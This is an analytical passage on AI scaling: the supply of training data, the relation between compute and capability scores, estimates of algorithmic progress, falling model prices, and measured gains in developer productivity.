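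Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data sources and sometimes paying for them. Companies can also digitise printed material. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), the AI researcher Will DePue gives the example of Anthropic's project to scan books.

DePue sees more potential in what companies know but have never published, such as their internal procedures, past cases and the unwritten knowledge of their staff. He argues that models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for them. No one has estimated this stock in tokens, and a token count would be a poor measure of its value. A model might learn more about insurance from a few thousand well-documented claims than from a trillion tokens of ordinary web text.

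A reader of DePue's essay objected that companies have good reasons not to sell their data. If a developer trains a model on a company's records, the company's competitors can use that model too. Many large customers already insist that the developer keep none of their data. The reader suggested instead a model that learns on the job within one company and passes nothing back to its developer. This would make the model more useful to that company without adding to the shared supply of training data.

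### Images, video and scientific data

The number of tokens in images and video depends on an arbitrary choice of how many to count per image or second of video. Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At its central guess of 22 tokens per image or second, that is about 440 trillion tokens, roughly as much as the text on the indexed web. The model Chameleon-34B uses 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the images alone would come to about 10 quadrillion tokens, although they would contain no more information than before.

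Villalobos and colleagues estimated that video on the internet amounts to 1,350 trillion tokens, at 30 tokens per second. Their inputs suggest about three times as much. Users upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so ten years of uploads come to nearly 300 trillion tokens, but the paper counts them as 100 trillion before scaling up to include the rest of the internet.

Epoch AI estimated that the total supply of data by 2030, including images, video and audio, will be between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition. The upper end would be enough for 100 times the compute with almost any design, and close to enough for a tenfold cut in reducible loss. But this assumes that a token of video is as useful as a token of text, and there is little research on whether training on video improves a model's writing or reasoning.

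Speech in videos is more clearly useful, because developers can transcribe it. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second. Even if people talked without pause in all 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would contain about 33 trillion tokens, less than half of the additional text needed for ten times the compute.

Machines can produce more video, which gives it an advantage over text. Manufacturers made 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would capture about 20,000 times as much video as is now on the internet. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that scientific instruments in astronomy and genomics produce data equivalent to a million trillion tokens, but most of it is repetitive or noisy, and it may not help with language.

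### Paying people to write

Developers could also commission new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This assumes they work every day of the year. With 250 working days, the total falls to 48 trillion words.

The full 70 trillion words are about 88 trillion tokens, almost exactly the difference between the 41 trillion tokens of the largest estimated run and the 129 trillion for a run with ten times its compute. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour and a typing speed of 40 words a minute, they would cost $290 billion, or $3.30 per thousand tokens. People who have to think about what they write might manage only 500 words an hour, which would make each token almost five times as expensive. Villalobos and colleagues considered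 the method uneconomical except for small amounts of special data.

DePue estimates that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year on special data from outside vendors, not including their own efforts. He expects this to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to double almost every year. No news report seems to have confirmed the $7 billion. The only company figure he gives, which he describes as a rumour, is $2 billion in revenue for Mercor, a firm that hires experts to produce training data. He also views the industry favourably and expects it to remain a good business until AI no longer needs human data.

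If the $7 billion is right, data still costs far less than compute. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data became the main obstacle to progress, but by these numbers it hasn't.

At $3.30 per thousand tokens, $7 billion would buy about 2 trillion tokens of ordinary prose, too little to matter for pretraining. The same money would be much more useful spent on graded tasks, because a model can attempt each one many times. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes ten hours to write a difficult problem and a reliable way to grade it, each problem costs $1,000. Using 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute, with attempts staying the same length, would require adding at least 150,000 problems to an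 existing 50,000, at a cost of $150 million. A millionfold increase in that compute, which Ord considers equivalent to one GPT-sized step, would require 2 billion problems and cost $2 trillion.

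## The record of released models: compute against capability

Extra training text is worth paying for only if the larger training runs that use it produce better models. Since 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 21 points for every tenfold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs, which is nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Compute alone probably accounts for about half of that rise. The rest comes from better methods and data, which together reduce the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher. GPT-5 then scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

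### Growth in compute, index scores and time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. That pace may be hard to keep up. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while their developers get a rising share of that supply.

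Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its December 2025 dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends*, gives 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, Epoch AI gets 14 points a year. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year.

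The doubling of the pace in 2024 is less certain than the pace itself. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated scores that grew steadily, and it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time. On the real scores it found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of their twofold threshold.

The highest score so far, 174, is unconfirmed. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists it without a date and gives GPT-4 a score of 122, down from 125.8. If GPT-5's score is still 150, the best model is now about as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above GPT-4 on the older figures.

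Estimates for time horizons disagree more. METR's first paper found that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, though the pace may have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five. A tenfold increase takes almost two years at seven months per doubling and little more than one year at four. METR's figures for individual models fit the faster rates better. The horizon doubled about every four and a half months from GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.6 (just under 12 hours, February 2026).

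METR's task suite may not be able to settle the question. METR can only measure a model's time horizon if the model fails enough of the tasks, and the longest tasks take people somewhat over 20 hours.

### Twenty-one points per tenfold

Fivefold growth a year is log₁₀ 5 = 0.70 orders of magnitude. Dividing 15 ECI points a year by 0.70 gives about 21 points per tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew only fourfold a year, the figure would be 25.

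This is a correlation between two quantities that both rose over time, and it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The same division for the years before April 2024 gives 11 points. Compute probably didn't become twice as useful that spring, when developers were also starting to train reasoning models, improving their algorithms, cleaning up their text and letting models write longer answers. Epoch AI describes in a newsletter a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. A developer who multiplied compute by ten and changed nothing else should therefore expect fewer than 21 points.

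Families of models come closer to a controlled experiment, because a developer trains several sizes with the same methods and data. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, to fit the line

capability = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. The average slope k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units on their scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 20 points apart on the ECI, are 0.84 units apart on this scale, so 0.39 units is about 9 ECI points. The slopes of the single families correspond to 7 to 11 points.

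Epoch AI's later ECI scores for the same models are more scattered. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scores 19 points above the version with 7 billion, which took about a tenth of the compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, but going from 70 to 405 billion added only 3.5. That slowdown could be noise, since the interval for the largest model's score runs from 115 to 131. It could also come from a lack of text, since Meta trained all three sizes on the same collection.

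### Estimating the gain from better methods

Ho and colleagues estimated how much improvements in algorithms and data add to effective compute. They took each leading model's capability and subtracted k × ln F, the part that compute explains. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 units a year. By this estimate, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year to get the same rise from compute alone.

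These numbers also allow the gains to be split between compute and better methods. Leading models gained 0.55 units a year. Fivefold growth in compute explains 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 of that, which leaves 0.28 for better methods, close to the 0.297 that Ho and colleagues estimated. But the split depends heavily on the slope. The estimated improvement in methods is fourfold a year using the Llama 2 family's slope and twentyfold using Llama 3.1's.

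A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell across successive models. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so one odd pair can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. An estimate from that pair alone would be a fivefold reduction per month, which compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year.

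Epoch AI's newsletter collects the published estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The oldest, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, is a 3x reduction in pretraining compute each year. In 2025, Scher drew lines through the models that used the least compute at each capability level and found a median reduction of 16x a year. A weighted average of the same lines gives nearly 60x. The newsletter's author, who worked on the 2024 estimate, now guesses 10x.

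| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons and compute | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues | Slope from Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues | Cheapest model at each level | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | Overall judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x |
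| Scher (2025) | Overall judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached. Followers have an advantage because they can train on the output of the leading model. According to the newsletter, this reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't let the leader reach a higher one with the same compute. A catch-up rate of 20x a year therefore can't predict how fast the best models will improve.

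The estimates also differ in their assumptions. The 2024 model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. No estimate fully covers post-training, because few developers publish how much compute it takes. Even so, different approaches all point to compute savings of several-fold a year. A direct comparison also supports this: the open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

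If compute grows fivefold a year and the ECI rises by 15 points, each estimate of progress in methods implies a different return on effective compute:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | ECI points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 5x (physical compute only) | 21 |
| 3x | 15x | 13 |
| 6x | 30x | 10 |
| 10x | 50x | 9 |
| 20x | 100x | 7.5 |
| 60x | 300x | 6 |

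The 9 points from the Llama families fit a yearly gain of 6x to 10x. This is only weak confirmation, because Ho and colleagues used the Llama slope to arrive at 6x.

### Gains that depend on scale

All of these calculations assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. To match the loss of an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times less. If both trends are extended to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less.

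A developer who switched to transformers once and afterwards only added compute would thus seem to make algorithmic progress every year. In "five times the compute and three times the efficiency", the efficiency gain depends partly on the growth in compute, so some of it would stop if compute stopped growing.

Most of the 20,000-fold saving came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so one of the largest advances in method was a decision to train on more text. The other changes tested, such as newer ways of encoding word positions, added little.

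The result at 10²³ FLOP is a bold extrapolation. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the lines had to be extended by at least five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and took their figure for better data from earlier studies. Their total is 2.23x a year, lower than most of the other estimates.

### How much may come from better data

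GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two designs have much in common. The newsletter's author finds it hard to believe that algorithms explain a gain that large and suspects that better data explains most of it.

He credits the case for data to Beren Millidge. Early developers trained on barely filtered web pages, while later ones filter heavily, choose their mix of sources carefully and add text that models have written for particular tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

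Distillation from a larger model can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, a more than 30-fold saving. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so some of the apparent efficiency in these estimates comes from compute that someone else used to train a larger model.

No one has reliably estimated what share of the progress comes from data. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, which counts against data as the main cause. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues split their 2024 estimate, most of the gain appeared to come from needing fewer tokens rather than fewer parameters, but small changes to the fit could reverse this result.

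If better data explains much of the record, the amount of text is a poor guide to what a developer needs. A laboratory that gets ten times the effective compute from cleaner or rewritten text may need no more tokens than before. This is plausible for small models, because the controlled experiments with rewritten web pages cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of 5 to 10.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

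With GPT-4.5, OpenAI came close to testing the effect of a tenfold increase in pretraining alone. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" with the model. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4, and scored 137.2 on the ECI, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4.

A gain of 11 points is half what the overall trend predicts for ten times the compute. It is close to the 9 points from the Llama families, even though OpenAI had two years to improve its methods. If those methods had improved threefold a year, effective compute would have grown more than 80-fold, and the return would be only 6 points per tenfold increase. The most likely reason for the small gain is that the main new method of those years was reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not have. The scores are also uncertain enough that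 the two models' intervals overlap slightly.

A rough comparison with GPT-4 gives no sign that returns to compute collapsed with GPT-4.5, though many people thought the model showed that scaling had stopped working. Months before its release, OpenAI staff told reporters that the model, then called Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. But the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 also involved a much larger increase in compute. By the formula for training compute, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4 took over 60 times as much. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, has an ECI score of 104.6, which is 21 points below GPT-4. The gain was therefore about 12 points per tenfold of compute, almost the same as for GPT-4.5. This figure is uncertain because InstructGPT's true score could be anywhere from 80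 to 112.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark results rise with pretraining compute. It finds that GPT-4.5's results match or exceed what this trend predicts.

GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI for other reasons. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said the company probably thought the model was worse at programming than a smaller Claude model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 had a higher ECI score than the Claude model, but a single overall score doesn't show differences in particular skills. OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models by then. It built o1, its first full reasoning model, on GPT-4o and released it two months before GPT-4.5. o1 scores 142.3, 14 points above GPT-4o and 5 above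 GPT-4.5. OpenAI got that gain from reinforcement learning and longer answers, without a larger pretraining run.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI concentrated on training after the pretraining stage. Had GPT-5 followed the earlier pattern of about 100 times more compute per generation, its pretraining would have taken some 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5's ECI score is still 13 points higher than GPT-4.5's. Because compute fell, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in training compute is meaningless here.

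GPT-5 itself took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but all the experiments and training runs behind it probably took more in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the fall in training compute to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would take more than GPT-4.5.

### Ten times the compute and the length of tasks

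Whitfill and colleagues looked for a direct link between training compute and time horizons. They took two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly in method. For most of the models they inferred the horizon from benchmark scores. For Llama they also measured it on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, the results lay close to straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude of compute, which gives

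horizon ∝ (A × F)^0.454

where F is again training compute and A is the multiplier from better methods. Ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 10^0.454 times as long, or 2.8 times. A tenfold horizon takes 10^(1/0.454), or about 160 times the effective compute.

The results of Ho and colleagues give a somewhat higher return. They found that the horizon grows as e^(3.69 × capability) across the models METR has tested. With the average Llama slope, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 4.2, and a tenfold horizon takes about 40 times the compute. With the Llama 3.1 slope alone, the multiple falls to 2.8, the same as Whitfill's.

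If methods stayed the same, a tenfold longer horizon would need 40 to 160 times the compute. According to the three fits to experiments with fresh text, that much compute would need about 4 to 16 times as many tokens. The largest run estimated by September 2025 is suited to 41 trillion tokens, so a tenfold longer horizon would need roughly 180 to 640 trillion. The central estimate of the usable supply, 300 trillion, is within this range.

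Developers have not had to find that much text, because their methods improved. GPT-5's horizon is 50 to 61 times as long as GPT-4's, which by Whitfill's formula takes 5,500 to 8,600 times the effective compute. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and therefore less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Better methods must then have supplied a factor of at least 550 to 860 in under two and a half years, or about 14x to 17x a year. That is far above the 3.5x a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Either progress in methods sped up with reasoning training, or the formula does not apply to GPT-5 because it was fitted to small open models without such training.

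Even among the open models, the largest fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that the fixed training text of Llama 3.1 was the cause. When they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula, the variation explained by a shared slope rose from 91% to 95%. A curve with falling returns explained 97%. They call the evidence consistent with a constant slope but not decisive.

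They also used the formula to forecast what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, progress in methods depends on compute for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. They assume that researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for scarce compute with better ideas. With human labour added to the model, horizon growth still falls by 45%, instead of 50%. But the starting trend, a doubling every seven months, already looks too slow. METR's estimates of the horizon more than tripled in the six months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6.

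### One standard deviation per tenfold

The gain can also be expressed in standard deviations of human ability. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in the Redwood Research article that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds slightly more than one. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone two above ranks about 50,000th, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. Equal steps in ability therefore improve a person's rank by a factor of 3, then 6, then almost 20, so "one standard deviation better" doesn't translate into a fixed multiple.

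Part of his evidence comes from exams with known human score distributions. He converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's percentiles on these exams into standard deviations and took the difference.

| Examination | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics (university entrance) | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate school entrance) | 1.0 |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 1.2 |
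| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus (advanced school mathematics) | 1.9 |

The average gap between the two models is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that they differ in effective compute by a factor of 10 to 30, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He also compared three reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, on competition programming and on the AIME mathematics contest. o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 took ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt considers a similar factor plausible between o1-preview and o1.

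The two kinds of evidence concern different kinds of compute. GPT-4 had more pretraining, while the steps from o1-preview to o3 were tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute. In Ord's example, the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by less than 10%. The two gains were similar in size but came from very different increases in total compute, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

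The tests are also very different from professional work. People who sit the LSAT are not yet lawyers, and the SAT draws on a much broader group than any profession. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes standard deviations from the general population with those from single fields, and describes the error bars as huge. He expects progress near the top of the human range to be slower than the rule predicts. Other comparisons give higher figures. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, suggests 2 to 4. He gives these less weight than the record of language models.

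## Measurements of price, speed and work done

Dollars, hours and finished pieces of work can be multiplied, unlike standard deviations of ability, but a tenfold change in one of them rarely means a tenfold change in another. The lowest price of a given benchmark result has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, while the average market price, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year. At a software company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools, the number of code changes per developer took ten months to double. Some of these gains required much more training text, while others required no additional text.

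### The price of a token

Epoch AI measured how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Its researchers picked a benchmark score and recorded the price per million tokens each time a cheaper model reached it. GPT-4 scored 33% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and these models matched or beat it at ever lower prices:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
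| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI gets 40-fold a year by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the prices instead of comparing the first with the last. Across six benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

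The 900-fold annual price fall is an extrapolation, and no price in the data fell that far in a year. The fastest trend, in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900-fold figure extends that pace to twelve months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls came in the last year of its data and may not persist.

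### The price of an answer

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, and reasoning models need many. If the price per token falls 50-fold while answers become five times as long, the price per answer falls only 10-fold.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. Then they fitted the formula

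ln(price) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × t

where t is the time in years. The term with b allows for better models costing more, and c is the yearly change in price at a fixed score. Their main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since buyers have little reason to choose it.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open models only | Open models, after allowing for cheaper chips |
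|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | Too few models | Too few models |

The last two columns separate the causes of the fall in price. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the faster fall among all models to shrinking profit margins, which would account for a factor of 2.5 on AIME. Cheaper chips account for another factor of 1.4. That leaves about 3x a year for technical progress, which includes better training data and distillation. The programming result is too uncertain to use because its interval includes a price rise.

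Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower because they count tokens, include many more models, and start later, in April 2024, which leaves out any unusually fast early falls. The last reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI found the fastest falls at the end of its period.

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that prices fall 13-fold a year when the number of tokens used is also counted. It tracks the cheapest model at each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Its most striking example, described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, is the price of answering GPQA Diamond questions at a given score. OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004. Epoch AI puts the fall at 725-fold, or at least 80-fold a year,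 which is much faster than its overall estimate.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. On average across the five benchmarks, the price of a given score drops 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it and 32% a quarter two years later, which compound to 75-fold and just under 5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A possible reason, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall reflects lower profits rather than lower costs of producing answers.

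Longer-run figures are less reliable. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that prices fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years, but Epoch AI's own price data start in 2023, and the earlier part is an extrapolation. Developers may also tune models to well-known benchmarks, and few customers switch to the cheapest model whenever a new one appears.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If each token becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as many tokens, the record costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer rose 3.7-fold a year among the best-value models, but only twofold after adjusting for their higher cost.

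Redwood Research's "affordable" time horizon combines cost with task length. It is the longest task that a model has a more than 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost, from 1/4 to 1/32. Models fail more often on longer tasks, but their successful attempts are more likely to stay within the budget. A tenfold rise in the ordinary horizon therefore doesn't determine how much the affordable one grows.

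### The average price on the market

These studies follow the models that give the best value. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead measures prices across the market, much as a statistical office tracks consumer prices. A conventional index, which follows each model's price from month to month, fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It misses most of the improvement because developers seldom cut a model's price and instead release a better model at a similar price.

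To include new models, Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and fitted the formula

ln(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

Here b describes how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how the price changed at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which is only a factor of 1.7. Half of the fall came from two months in which models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026.

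The rate is slow partly because the index gives popular and unpopular models equal weight. Zhu could test this only for 56 models on one marketplace in 2025. The adjusted price of those models fell 7-fold over the year when all were weighted equally, and 21-fold when heavily used models were given more weight. These models were clearly unlike the whole market, but the test suggests that typical buyers may have gained more than the headline index shows.

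Although dollars have a true zero, a price adjusted for capability also depends on the size of the steps on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones showed signs that developers may have trained on the questions. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998), but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%.

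Zhu tried to measure the price of whole tasks but did not succeed. He multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. He had only one token count per model, from July or August 2026, so he had to apply it to all earlier months. Three versions of the index, covering different periods, gave yearly changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and each was too uncertain to show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu withdrew the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. His task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at their level in Epoch AI's study, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure either.

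| Study | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token from the cheapest model at a given score | 50x (9x to 900x) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | An answer from the cheapest model at a given score | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | 5x to 12x |
| Zhu | A token at a given capability, averaged over the market | 1.7x (1.4x to 2.4x across methods) |

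### How much text a price cut needs

Cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and quantization require no training text. Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, and Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* names it as a cause of the price fall. Smaller models usually need more text, and the investment firm a16z lists overtraining among the reasons cheap models have improved.

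For example, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021, according to Epoch AI's data. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 matched its MMLU score for $0.15 per million tokens in April 2024, a 400-fold cut. The Llama model was 22 times smaller and was trained on 50 times as much text. If the cost of running a model is proportional to its size, the smaller size accounts for a factor of 22, which leaves a factor of about 18 for better chips, better software and competition.

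GPT-3 left a lot of room for this because it had far too little text for its size. A model that already has the best split between parameters and text leaves much less. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving such a model raises the part of its loss due to size by 27%. To compensate, the part due to limited text has to fall by 29%, which takes 2.5 times as much text. Further cuts quickly become impractical:

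| Model size | Text needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5x | 1.3x |
| One third | 6.3x | 2.1x |
| One quarter | 18x | 4.5x |
| One fifth | 70x | 14x |
| Less than about one seventh | No amount is enough | |

The limit is about one sixth in one of the other two fits to experiments with fresh text, and about one tenth in the other. More text of the same kind can't realistically cut the price tenfold at the same loss by itself, so at least part of the cut has to come from better data, better methods or cheaper computation.

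### A faster step and a faster job

Anthropic gives its models code for training an AI model and measures how much faster they can make it run. The speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. But in September 2026 the company found no sustained doubling of the overall pace of its research.

The two results are compatible, because speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others. If a step takes up a share f of a job and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

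1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose half of a ten-hour job becomes ten times faster. The job then takes 5.5 hours, so it is 1.8 times as fast.

| Share of the job that speeds up | 3x faster | 10x faster | 52x faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07x | 1.10x | 1.11x | 1.11x |
| 50% | 1.5x | 1.8x | 1.96x | 2x |
| 90% | 2.5x | 5.3x | 8.5x | 10x |
| 99% | 2.9x | 9.2x | 34x | 100x |

If one step originally takes half of a job's time, increasing that step's speedup from 3-fold to 52-fold makes the whole job only 31% faster. Making the whole job ten times faster requires speeding up more than 90% of it, counting any time spent waiting for experiments, meetings and checks.

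Anthropic's task also measures how fast the code runs, not how fast researchers work. The multiple depends on the starting code, since slow code is easy to improve. If models could make a leading developer's real training code ten times faster, that would equal ten times the compute, and using that compute well would take 2.5 to 3.5 times as much text. But if the code already reaches a third of the chips' theoretical maximum, running the same calculations more efficiently can make it at most three times faster. Anthropic hasn't published how much training data it needed to get from 3-fold to 52-fold.

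The amount of work AI can do sometimes grows faster than the computing capacity it runs on. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Doubling developers' output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months with the help of AI. The measure was merged pull requests per developer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

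The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. A simple comparison of users and non-users would have exaggerated the effect, because early users were already more productive than their coworkers before they started.

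A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. The company as a whole got close to doubling its output only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. Developers still had to decide what to build, direct the tools and review the results, so writing only a tenth of the changes themselves did not let them produce ten times as many.

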